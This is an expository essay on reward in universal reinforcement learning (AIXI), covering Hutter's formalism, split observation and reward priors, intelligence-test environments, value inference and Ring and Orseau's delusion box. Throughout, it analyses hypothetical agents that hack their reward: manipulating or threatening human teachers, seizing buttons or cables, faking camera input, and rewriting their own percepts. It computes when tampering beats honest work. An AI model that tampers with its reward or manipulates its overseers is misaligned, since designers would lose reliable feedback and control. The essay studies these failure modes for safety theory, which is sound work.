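# Where the reward comes from in universal reinforcement learning

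## AIXI and the source of its reward

Universal reinforcement learning is the theoretical study of agents that learn to maximise reward in any computable environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, with a number as feedback. This usually assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the present state alone determines the probabilities of what comes next (the Markov assumption), and that the agent can recover from any mistake (roughly, ergodicity). The universal theory makes none of these assumptions. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a survey of the field, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe its central question as what optimal behaviour is when one assumes as little as possible about the environment.

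The central model is AIXI, an idealised agent that dates from 2000. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) builds it from two older theories: Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which covers any sequence a computer could generate, and sequential decision theory, which specifies how an agent should act over many steps when it knows the odds. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition sums over all programs and no procedure can determine which of them ever finish. It defines what a learner with unlimited computing power would do.

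AIXI's only goal is reward. To make it win at chess or keep a house clean, someone has to arrange for it to receive reward when it does so. Something in the world therefore has to produce the reward, such as a scoring program, a sensor or a person with a button. The agent acts on that same world. Whether it does the task or tries to manipulate whatever produces the reward depends on how the theory models reward production, which formalisms in this field do differently.

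### The interaction loop

The agent and the environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent chooses an action aₖ, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent's choice may depend on the whole history, which is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of such agents in a small gridworld, where each percept contains only four observation bits and a reward. The agent can step in four directions or stand still. Each bit describes one neighbouring tile, with a 1 for a wall. The agent receives −1 for walking over an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall and, with some fixed probability, 100 on a tile that hides a dispenser. A history might begin: right, (0100, −1); right, (0100, −1); down, (0000, 100). The bits don't distinguish a dispenser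 from an empty tile, so the agent can find dispensers only through its rewards.

Rewards can also be rare. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move, and the agent receives a 1 only at the end of a game it has won. An agent that considered only its next reward would play very badly, so it has to add up rewards over a period much longer than a game.

Hutter models the agent and its environment as Turing machines running programs p and q, respectively. The programs share two tapes: p writes actions on one for q to read, and q writes percepts on the other for p to read. Each program also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. This makes AIXI a dualistic agent, one that computes outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts.

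In this model, an environment is a rule that turns the actions so far into the percepts so far. A simple one might return observation 1 and reward 1 whenever the last two actions were the same, and 0 for both otherwise. The model also allows random environments. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a program that ignores the agent's actions and outputs observation 1 with probability 0.8 and observation 0 with probability 0.2. Under that program, the history a, 1, a, 0, b, 1, where a and b are actions, has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Hutter gets the same effect from deterministic programs by replacing the randomness with uncertainty about which program is running.

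### The universal prior

If the agent knew q, the program that computes its environment, it could search for the best policy. It does not know q, so it starts from a prior, which assigns a weight to every program that q might be. AIXI's prior gives a program of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Every computable environment gets some weight, in the spirit of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the facts. Simpler environments get more, as Ockham's razor suggests.

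The weights come from Solomonoff. Suppose a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, reads coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular 20-bit program is 2^−20. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x, which equals the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A string of a million ones has a high prior because a very short program prints it, while a typical string of a million coin flips has an extremely low prior because no program much shorter than the string prints it. Solomonoff proved that predictions from this prior converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. The shorter the source's shortest description, the smaller the bound on the total prediction error.

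The universal prior is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution, because the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. This happens because some programs print a string x and then run forever without printing another symbol. Their weight counts towards x but not towards any continuation of x. After some string, for example, the prior might give 0.6 to a next symbol of 0 and 0.3 to a next symbol of 1, leaving a gap of 0.1. Hutter considers the gap acceptable and correctable, but some later work interprets it as the agent's probability of dying.

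### The action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when the universal machine U runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ. Some of those percepts are already in the past, so any program that fails to reproduce them contributes nothing to the sum. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The remaining percepts are in the future, and the sum gives the weight of one possible future under one possible series of actions.

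The square bracket contains the total reward of that future, from the present cycle k to the last cycle of the agent's lifetime, m. The pairs of Σ and max work like a game-tree search. Each Σ averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each max picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in. They alternate because acting and perceiving alternate. The arg max at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. The agent performs it, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole computation.

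An example shows how the weights and the rewards trade off. Suppose that one cycle remains and that only two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 12, are still consistent with AIXI's history. Under the 10-bit program, the action *left* gives a reward of 1 and *right* gives 0. Under the 12-bit program, *left* gives 0 and *right* gives 3. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the 12-bit one, so *left* scores 4 × 1 = 4, *right* scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI chooses *left*. If the 12-bit program gave 5 for *right*, AIXI would choose *right*, even though it assigns that program a probability of only one in five.

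Hutter assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, a finite lifetime, and rewards between 0 and some maximum. AIXI is defined so that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. In 2003 Hutter expected stronger guarantees to follow, but some did not hold. Aslanides and colleagues note that AIXI does not in general explore enough to eventually act optimally, and that a bad choice of prior can make it perform poorly even in the long run.

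### The agent, the reward and the rest of the world

AIXI's formalism separates the source of the reward from the agent but not from the rest of the environment.

AIXI's boundary between agent and environment follows a general convention of reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, places the computation of reward outside the agent even when the hardware that does it is inside the agent's body. "Agent" here means the part that decides, and the body counts as environment. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its own "well-being" (battery level, condition of its body parts) with praise and punishment from teachers. The battery is inside the robot and the teachers are outside it, but both are part of the environment, and AIXI receives their contributions combined in a single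 number.

Without a reward, the model is symmetrical, with two programs exchanging strings. Hutter deliberately breaks the symmetry by putting the reward on the environment's side, because humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". This gives them less control than that phrase suggests. The agent's program cannot write a reward onto its own input tape, but its actions can still change what q writes there. They need to, since an agent whose actions never affected its reward would have nothing to learn from it. For example, the robot's decision program cannot give itself a 1 directly, but it can move an arm towards the teacher's button.

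In AIXI, each environment program outputs the observation and reward together as a single string, and the agent reads the reward from this percept. The reward process is whatever computes the reward, and the reward channel is the path by which the computed reward reaches the agent. A program q may well simulate both, and a person who studied its code might be able to identify them, but AIXI's definition does not distinguish them from the rest of the program. It uses only the program's length and output.

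Suppose a teacher watches a robot clean a room and presses a button that sends a 1 down a cable as its reward. A program that predicts this reward well might simulate the room, the teacher, the button and the cable, and output whatever comes out of the cable. That program also outputs 1s if the robot grabs the button, or cuts into the cable and applies a voltage. Nothing in the model corresponds to the distinction an observer would like to draw between the real reward, which is the teacher's judgement, and the robot's counterfeit of it. One can try to restore that distinction by giving the reward a program of its own.

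### Hutter on the human who hands out the reward

In a short 2003 passage on agents with bodies, Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward from its human teachers by psychologically manipulating or threatening them. He argues that any successful AI, not just AIXI, will bring this problem, because any intelligence superior to ours can manipulate us.

That may be true, but it doesn't change anything for AIXI. Hibbard, who traces the same discussion to Hutter's 2005 book, explains the mechanism more fully. The designers intend the agent to earn more reward by changing the world in ways that people value. But people are part of the agent's environment, so the agent may be able to do as well or better by changing the people. Hibbard calls this corruption of the reward generator and distinguishes it from self-delusion, in which an agent deceives itself about the rewards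 that come from the environment. The word "wireheading" covers both. It alludes to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for electric current rather than eat.

Hutter also considers a setting without manipulable humans, for instance one where the reward serves the agent's survival. He grants that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback in this setting. But he expects it will probably resist, because the hack is unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and he compares this to how most people refuse hard drugs.

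Nine years later, Hutter held the same view but was more guarded. His 2012 article lists questions about what would happen if someone let the AIXI robot loose in society, and he thinks it imperative to investigate some of them rigorously before anyone risks the experiment. One question is whether the robot would take "drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He answers that it likely would not, since an early death would make its long-term reward small. He then refers the reader to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which a delusion box lets an agent rewrite its own percepts. According to Hibbard, they conclude that reward-seeking agents will use such a device if they can. Hutter also lists the question of whether the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but he doesn't answer it.

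The argument from death, the only one Hutter offers against hacking, depends on how much total reward hacking would yield. If a thousand cycles remain and rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work at 0.6 a cycle earns 600 in all. A robot that shorts its reward wire and does nothing else until its battery fails 100 cycles later collects only 100, so AIXI would decline to do this. But the robot could also spend 50 cycles without reward securing both the wire and the charger, then collect 1 in each of the remaining 950. If that plan is certain to work, it is worth 950. If failure would mean no reward ever again, AIXI would still prefer the plan to honest work once it gave the plan better than about a 63 per cent chance of success.

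The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the premise that hacking shortens life. This is plausible for a human drug user, partly because the drug damages the judgement that the user needs to stay alive. But AIXI computes on a work tape that the environment cannot reach, so no hack of its reward impairs its planning. It has every reason to look after its battery and also hack its reward. The entry on suicide in Hutter's list applies the same reasoning. He writes that AIXI would likely kill itself if its upbringing had led it to believe in a heaven of maximal reward forever.

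### What the rule leaves out

The action rule has no penalty for seizing the teacher, the button or the cable. The square bracket adds up rewards regardless of how they came about. The weights depend on program length, and the condition on the last sum depends on what the programs output. The designer's intention, the teacher's freedom and the integrity of the cable matter only as far as they affect later rewards. Two equally probable futures with the same rewards count the same, even if the agent wins its chess games in one and has taken over the scoring in the other.

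A modified version of Aslanides and colleagues' gridworld illustrates this. In the original, when plenty of time remains, the best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest payout probability and stay on it. If that probability is 0.6, the agent receives an average reward of 60 per cycle. Now suppose a lever raises the probability to 1, and the round trip to it over empty tiles takes 20 cycles. The trip reduces the agent's reward by 20 × 61 = 1,220 compared with staying, but adds 40 in every cycle afterwards. An agent that knows about the lever will therefore pull it if more than about 50 cycles remain, whether the designers installed it for the agent's use or forgot to lock it away.

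This does not show that AIXI will seize its reward in any given world. It will do so where its history supports programs in which the attempt succeeds and yields more reward than the task. The mixture also contains programs in which the attempt fails, or in which the humans notice and permanently cut off the reward, and the evidence determines which programs gain weight. Some worlds offer no opportunity to seize the reward. In a chess simulator with fixed scoring, for example, no move can tamper with the score. And because AIXI does not explore everything, it may never discover an opportunity that exists. All of these limits depend on the particular environment and what the agent believes about it, and a designer who relies on them is relying on the agent's lack of opportunity.

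### One program, described as two

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind and co-authored by Hutter, can give a different impression of AIXI. It defines an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics govern how the state of the world changes and what the agent perceives of it. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state change and action. In this account, AIXI is uncertain about both, considers all computable versions of both as hypotheses, and gives simpler ones more weight.

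This is fair as an informal overview, which is all it claims to be. Any pair of dynamics and reward function forms a single program, and any program can be described as a changing state plus a rule that computes the reward from that state. But AIXI's prior weights each program as a whole by its length, and does not represent beliefs about the reward separately.

The reward function must return the reward that the agent receives in every state, including a reward of 1 in states where the robot holds the button or has cut into the cable. The phrase "reward function" can also mislead, because it suggests a standard that the agent's actions don't change, such as the teacher's opinion of a clean room. AIXI's uncertainty about the reward function is uncertainty about when it will receive a reward of 1. What the teacher wants matters to AIXI only because it helps predict those rewards.

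Genewein and colleagues also mention that AIXI cannot treat itself as part of the world, because it is incomputable and so lies outside the class of environments it considers. Models of embedded agents are meant to overcome this restriction.

They also remark that the reward signal gives the agent partial information about its task. In AIXI the reward is both evidence, since each reward eliminates the programs that predicted a different one, and the quantity that the agent maximises. The main alternatives to AIXI change what the agent maximises.

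AIXI maximises the reward it receives, wherever that comes from. One alternative is to let the agent compute its own score. Aslanides and colleagues allow for this by having the agent maximise a utility function of the history. An ordinary reward-seeker is the special case in which the function returns the latest reward, but other functions can do without external reward entirely. For one of the knowledge-seeking agents in their survey, the utility of a percept is the amount by which it reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Such an agent has no external reward signal to seize, but it may still be able to alter the channel through which its percepts arrive.

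Another alternative keeps the external reward but treats it only as evidence of a principal's hidden utility function, which the agent tries to maximise. The principal is the person or program whose judgement the reward should express. If the agent gets a reward by threatening the principal, and understands that it has done so, the reward is almost no evidence of what the principal wants, so the agent gains little from the threat.

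## Separate programs for observations and for rewards

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a single program that outputs the observation and the reward together. The most direct way to mark off the reward process is to use two programs instead. An observation program f takes the history h and the latest action and returns the observation. A reward program g takes the history, the action and the new observation, and returns the reward:

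oₖ = f(h, aₖ)

rₖ = g(h, aₖ, oₖ)

The natural prior weight for such a pair is 2^−(K(f) + K(g)), where K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. The rest of AIXI, including its action rule, can stay the same. This prior doesn't seem to have a published analysis, but its main properties follow from standard facts about description length.

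Suppose a cleaning robot gets its observations from a camera on its head and its rewards from a dirt sensor on the ceiling, which sends 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is dirty. Here f describes what the camera will show and g describes what the sensor will send. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that a Bayesian agent with binary rewards like these can learn as well in the limit as one with any other set of rewards.

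### Converting pairs into single programs, and back

Every pair is also a single environment, because a fixed piece of code can call f, pass the observation to g, and output both results. If this code takes c bits, the combined program needs at most K(f) + K(g) + c bits. Splitting therefore adds no hypotheses that AIXI doesn't already consider, and AIXI gives each pair at least 2^−c times the weight that the split prior does.

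Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same relation for a different split, between an agent's policy and its environment. They weight each pair by 2^−K(policy) × 2^−K(environment), and observe that the universal prior over whole histories gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this product prior gives it. They call the product prior less general because it assumes that policy and environment are independent.

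Conversely, suppose a deterministic program q produces both observations and rewards. Then f can run q and discard the rewards, while g runs q and discards the observations. Each takes about K(q) bits to describe, so the pair takes at most about 2K(q). Every such environment keeps some weight, but that weight may drop to its square, for example from 2^−100 to 2^−200.

Chance complicates this. Suppose a hidden coin decides both what the camera shows and what the sensor sends. If f and g each tossed a coin of their own, they would disagree half the time. The reward program has to use a conditional probability instead, namely the chance of each reward given the observation that has just arrived:

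P(o, r | h, a) = P(o | h, a) × P(r | h, a, o)

This identity holds for any probability distribution. If a program can compute the left side exactly, a little extra code is enough to compute each factor on the right, at least for observations that can occur. The total code length again at most roughly doubles.

The argument has a gap, however. In an equivalent formulation, AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a procedure can produce ever higher lower bounds on a probability, but need not show how close they are to it. The ratio of two such probabilities may not be lower semicomputable. Suppose the current bounds are 0.3 for an observation together with a reward of 1, and 0.4 for that observation with any reward. Their ratio is 0.75. If the second bound later rises to 0.6 while the first stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.5, so 0.75 was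 not a lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter note that the conditionals of a lower semicomputable semimeasure need not be lower semicomputable, and that this follows from a diagonal argument about the universal distribution. So the split works for every environment with exactly computable probabilities, but it may leave out some of the others that AIXI considers.

### A shared simulator

The two priors differ most when observations and rewards depend on the same hidden process. Suppose that simulating the room takes 100 bits, and that computing the camera image and the sensor's signal from the simulation takes 10 more bits each. A single program then takes 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 bits. With separate programs, each must contain its own copy of the simulator, so the pair takes 110 + 110 = 220 bits.

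Under a rival rule, the reward is 1 whenever the camera image shows no dirt. Suppose recognising dirt in an image takes 60 bits. The rule doesn't need the simulator, because g already receives the image as an input.

| Rule for the reward | One program | Two programs |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's signal in the simulated room | 120 bits | 220 bits |
| No dirt in the camera image | 170 bits | 170 bits |

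AIXI's prior gives the sensor rule 2^50 times the weight of the image rule, a factor of about a quadrillion. The split prior gives the image rule the same advantage over the sensor rule. In general, the split prior favours reward rules that depend on what the agent sees. In this example, it prefers any image rule shorter than 110 bits, while AIXI's prior prefers one only if it is shorter than 10. (These figures leave out a few bits of connecting code. The choice of universal machine also shifts all such lengths by a constant, which would matter less with a realistic simulator of many millions of bits.)

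The doubling applies only to information that g can't read from its inputs. If 60 of the simulator's 100 bits are a floor plan, and the robot's first observation displays that plan, then g can read it from the history. This shortens g from 110 bits to 50, and the two programs total 160 bits.

This preference can make the robot behave worse. Suppose the camera has so far always shown the same dirt that the sensor detected, so both rules fit the history. The robot considers hanging a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. With AIXI's prior, it expects the photograph only to block its view, but with the split prior, it expects a reward of 1 in every cycle without cleaning, so it hangs the photograph. If the sensor then sends 0 because the floor is dirty, that refutes the image rule, and the robot can go back to cleaning.

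If the reward depended on the camera image, AIXI's prior would be the misleading one, and the robot might never find out. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, of those it doesn't. If the robot never tries the photograph, the two priors can therefore disagree about it forever.

The split also slows down learning about rewards. Because the weight of a pair is the product of its two programs' weights, a wrong prediction lowers only the weight of the program that made it. Suppose the robot has worked out how the room behaves from months of video. Under AIXI's prior, it then needs only the 10-bit sensor readout to predict its rewards. Under the split prior, the video supplies inputs to the reward programs, but gives the robot no reason to expect that the simulator it has found also determines the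 reward.

Each time the agent is surprised, meaning that it gave the true percept a probability below one half, the weight of the true program at least doubles. If that weight starts at 2^−120, AIXI can be surprised at most 120 times, because the weight cannot exceed 1. With separate programs, the limits are 110 surprising observations and another 110 surprising rewards. In Hutter's chess example, where the only reward comes at the end of a won game, the agent might need to play a great many games before it reaches 110 surprising rewards.

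### The same motive to interfere

Splitting the environment changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal. The action rule still adds up received rewards, which are now the outputs of g. The agent directly chooses one of g's inputs, the action, and influences the others through its earlier actions. If the image rule is true, the robot can raise its reward by changing the image.

The agent can also interfere with the hardware. If shining a lamp into the ceiling sensor makes it send 1, a correct g has to include that effect. Tampering takes the agent to a history for which g returns a higher number, but it doesn't change g, which is a fixed function of histories. In this model, what Hibbard calls corruption of the reward generator is another way to get a high output from g.

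A designer might divide g further, with one program for the true state of the floor and another for the path from the sensor to the robot. These would correspond to the reward process and the reward channel. But an agent that still maximised the channel's output would only see more clearly where to interfere.

### Good and Evil as reward-givers

Some work on intelligence tests uses a separate process for rewards, though its purpose is fair scoring. *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2010) aims to define a general class of test environments that a computer can generate and whose complexity it can calculate. Two special agents, called Good and Evil, provide the rewards in these environments.

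Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe a small version on a 9 × 9 grid whose edges wrap around. Good and Evil each repeat a fixed series of moves, such as up, up, left, right, down, down. The tested agent's reward depends on its distance d from each of them:

r = 1/(d(agent, Good) + 1) − 1/(d(agent, Evil) + 1)

An agent that shares a cell with Good while Evil is 5 cells away receives 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A reward above 0.5 means that the agent is on Good's cell, because the first term is at most 0.5 anywhere else. The agent observes only the four neighbouring cells, so its reward often contains information about Good and Evil that its observation lacks. Both f and g would need the pattern of Good's and Evil's moves, just as both programs needed the room simulator in the cleaning example.

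The fuller version replaces the grid with a randomly generated network of cells. Good and Evil leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit, and they follow the same pattern of behaviour, so an agent that moves at random scores 0 on average. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, get a similar balance from the prior instead. They measure intelligence by adding up an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. If the universal machine and the encodings have certain symmetries, agents that ignore their rewards score exactly 0.

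*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) tested several agents in these networks. In one example with eight cells and 10,000 steps, an agent that moved to Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell averaged close to 0.5. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, slowly reached about 0.625. An agent that knew Good's next position reached about 0.83.

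The test gives the whole environment a single complexity, even though Good and Evil are a separate part of it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues join the description of the network to the pattern of Good and Evil's moves, compress the two together, and multiply the compressed length by the length of the pattern. In the eight-cell example, the compressed length is 60 and the pattern has 9 moves, so the complexity is 540. Compressing the parts together counts shared structure only once, as AIXI's prior does. The two parts do not correspond to f and g, because the pattern determines both where Good and Evil appear in the observations and where they leave rewards.

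The tested agent has little chance to corrupt this reward process because, in these experiments, Good and Evil follow their sequence whatever the agent does. The class also excludes any "heaven" or "hell", a situation in which the agent is stuck and its rewards no longer depend on its actions, so one successful intervention can't guarantee high rewards from then on. The reward process is protected by these restrictions, not by being separate. The general definition, however, allows agents to react to one another. If Good were programmed to approach the tested agent, the agent could lead it around, although Evil would come along too because it must behave in the same way.

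### Sezener's proposal: inferring a person's values

In the models so far, the agent receives a reward and tries to predict it. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) instead proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour, because human values are too complex to formalise by hand. This is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Sezener cites both Solomonoff and Hutter, and a universal version of the idea would give every computable reward function a weight that shrinks with its length.

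This moves the reward function from the environment at large into a particular person. The machine needs no reward signal to learn it, so it receives no number that it could inflate. But it has to separate what the person wants from how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour does not determine a unique combination of planning method and reward function, even with a reasonable prior favouring simple combinations.

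The LessWrong post *humans have no values* gives three simple ways to explain everything a person does. The first combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward function that returns 1 for exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else. The second combines a planner that always chooses the worst option with the negative of that reward function. The third uses a planner that has the behaviour written into it and ignores rewards, so it is compatible with any reward function. The complexity moves between the planner and the reward function, but the pair as a whole does not seem to become more complex. A prior of the form 2^−(K(planner) + K(reward function)) therefore gives little help in choosing between these pairs.

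The split between f and g does not have this problem, because the agent receives both the observations and the rewards. Their joint probabilities determine both factors in the identity above for every observation that can occur. A machine studying a person observes only the behaviour that the person's planner and reward function produce together.

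## The delusion box: an agent that controls its own input

In AIXI's formalism, the tricks a robot might use to interfere with its rewards, such as cutting into a cable, are hidden inside an environment program. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) make these tricks a fixed part of the model by adding a device that sits between the environment and the agent and rewrites every percept as the agent instructs. They then ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

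### How the box works

The world outside the agent, which Ring and Orseau call the global environment, has two parts. The inner environment contains everything a designer would care about, such as the room, the dirt and the sensor. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. In each cycle the agent chooses a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where aᵉ is an ordinary action for the inner environment and d is a program for the box. The inner environment returns a percept oᵉ, and the agent receives

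o = d(oᵉ)

At the start, d is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other function. One choice of d turns "dirty floor, reward 0" into "dirty floor, reward 1". Another returns the same picture of a clean floor in every cycle, whatever the camera records. The inner environment has no access to d.

The reward process is therefore part of the inner environment, and the box sits in the reward channel. The ceiling sensor still computes the correct reward, but the agent receives a different one.

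Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. They also describe a milder problem, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to turn in circles. A better scoring rule would stop the circling but not the use of the box, because the agent can overwrite the result of any scoring rule. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for current systems. It treats wireheading as the special case of reward hacking in which an agent tampers with the measurement, and argues that solving it requires an architecture in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals.

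The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. It has a set of possible actions and has to learn what they do. For AIXI, the box and the inner environment together are one more program, so its action rule applies unchanged.

### Four agents with one planner

Ring and Orseau's agents all plan as AIXI does, with a prior ρ over programs. They differ in the utility they assign to a history h and in how much weight they give to utility at each future step. In the table, ρ(h) is the combined prior weight of all programs that fit h.

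| Agent | Utility of a history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, all equally |
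| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

The reinforcement-learning agent is AIXI when ρ is replaced by AIXI's prior. The goal-seeker can reach its goal at most once, and the goal depends only on its observations. If the goal is checkmate, the agent has to see a checkmate, whether or not there is a chessboard in front of it. The prediction-seeker always guesses the observation that ρ makes most probable. The knowledge-seeker's utility rises as it learns, because ρ(h) falls whenever an observation rules out some of the remaining programs.

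### The reward maximiser

Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to a box existing, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. The agent can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. This yields 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward from trying to use the box is at least P per step.

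Leaving the box alone yields r per step if there is a box. If there isn't, it yields at most 1. This option is therefore worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent must prefer the box once

P > P·r + 1 − P

which rearranges to P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that can average a reward of 0.5 without the delusion box will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent. The threshold approaches 100 per cent as the average approaches the maximum reward of 1, and an agent that already receives 1 in every step has nothing to gain from the box.

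Ring and Orseau say the agent will use the box *no later than* this point, and it may well use it much earlier. The calculation assumes that the honest agent would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box but only r in a world with one. If honest work earns r in both worlds and a failed attempt earns nothing, the threshold drops to P > r, which is 50 and 90 per cent in the two examples.

The calculation also assumes that the choice is final. Suppose instead that 1,000 steps remain, that honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, and that the agent can try the box once and return to work if nothing happens. A failed trial loses 0.9, while a successful one raises the total reward from 900 to 1,000. The trial is therefore worthwhile if P exceeds about 0.9 per cent and the trial does no lasting damage.

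The agent needs to falsify only the reward. It can leave the rest of each percept intact, so it keeps an accurate view of the room while it ignores the dirt. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use and point out that, unlike the human, the agent keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. The early death that Hutter expected to deter AIXI from such "drugs" is no threat here, because in this part of the model the agent cannot die. (The second half of the paper lets the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes survival matter.)

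The agent now has little reason to prefer one action in the room over another. If it is certain of what the box does, every inner action leads to the same stream of 1s, and Ring and Orseau's planner breaks ties lexicographically. A robot with the actions *clean*, *left* and *right* would therefore go on cleaning for ever, because *clean* comes first alphabetically.

The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its utility. Ring and Orseau note that this requirement would not keep the agent away from the delusion box. The box really does increase the utility that the designers wrote down.

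### The goal-seeker

The goal-seeker can falsify the evidence that it has reached its goal, though it has no reward to falsify. Let |o⁺| be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and let l be the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal without the box. Reaching the goal after n steps is worth 2^−n, so each step of delay halves the value of success.

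If the box exists, the agent can have it output the string o⁺ straight away, so this plan is worth at least P × 2^−|o⁺|. The honest route is worth at most 2^−l, whether or not there is a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 2^(|o⁺| − l)

Suppose the robot's goal is to see a clean floor, one picture of a clean floor satisfies the goal, and cleaning takes 10 steps. Then |o⁺| = 1 and l = 10, so the threshold is 2^−9, or about 0.2 per cent. If cleaning takes 20 steps, the threshold falls to one in 524,288. If it takes two steps, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if it takes only |o⁺| steps, the box offers no advantage.

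These thresholds are tiny because the agent discounts the future so steeply. It accepts a 99 per cent risk of failure because reaching the goal nine steps later would lose more than 99 per cent of the value. If it only had to see a clean floor at some point in the next 1,000 steps, a reliable honest route would be worth 1, and the box could at best equal that. A goal-seeker without discounting would prefer the box only if it thought the box more likely to work than its own cleaning. Ring and Orseau's conclusion about goal-seekers therefore depends more on their choice of discounting than their conclusion about reward maximisers does.

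Unlike the reward maximiser, the goal-seeker also can no longer observe the real world, because it has to replace its observations with invented ones. Ring and Orseau think this resembles human delusion more closely.

### The prediction-seeker

The prediction-seeker gets its utility from correct guesses, and nothing is easier to predict than a box it has set to output zeros. The argument that it will set the box this way relies on the same limit that applies to AIXI's surprises. A predictor that assigns the true environment a prior weight of 2^−100 makes at most about 100 errors.

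Ring and Orseau reason that the agent needs far fewer errors to become convinced that there is a delusion box than to find out which program is its environment, because the programs that contain a box have more combined weight than any one of them. If their combined weight is 2^−20, the agent needs about 20 errors. Once these programs hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence and makes no more errors.

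The count of 20 is only a heuristic. Errors also eliminate programs with boxes, so the share of such programs needn't pass one half after 20 errors. It is guaranteed to do so only once the true program dominates, and by then the agent can predict the inner environment anyway. In a model where every environment is a deterministic program, the box can prevent at most about 100 of the prediction-seeker's errors in this example, however long the agent runs. That may still be reason enough to use it, since a real environment would be so complex that the agent might make errors throughout any realistic horizon. But the prediction-seeker's incentive ends once it can predict the inner environment, whereas the reward maximiser gains from the box at every step.

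### Why the knowledge-seeker stays out

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from input it can already predict. Suppose again that the programs with a box have a total weight of 2^−20 and the true program has a weight of 2^−100. If the agent sets the box to output zeros, every program with such a box predicts zeros. Observing zeros can then eliminate only programs without one, so ρ(h) cannot fall below 2^−20. With the box switched off, observations from the inner environment can keep eliminating programs until ρ(h) approaches 2^−100. The agent prefers a lower ρ(h), so it will not "consistently use" the box, as Ring and Orseau put it, though an occasional experiment with it could still be informative.

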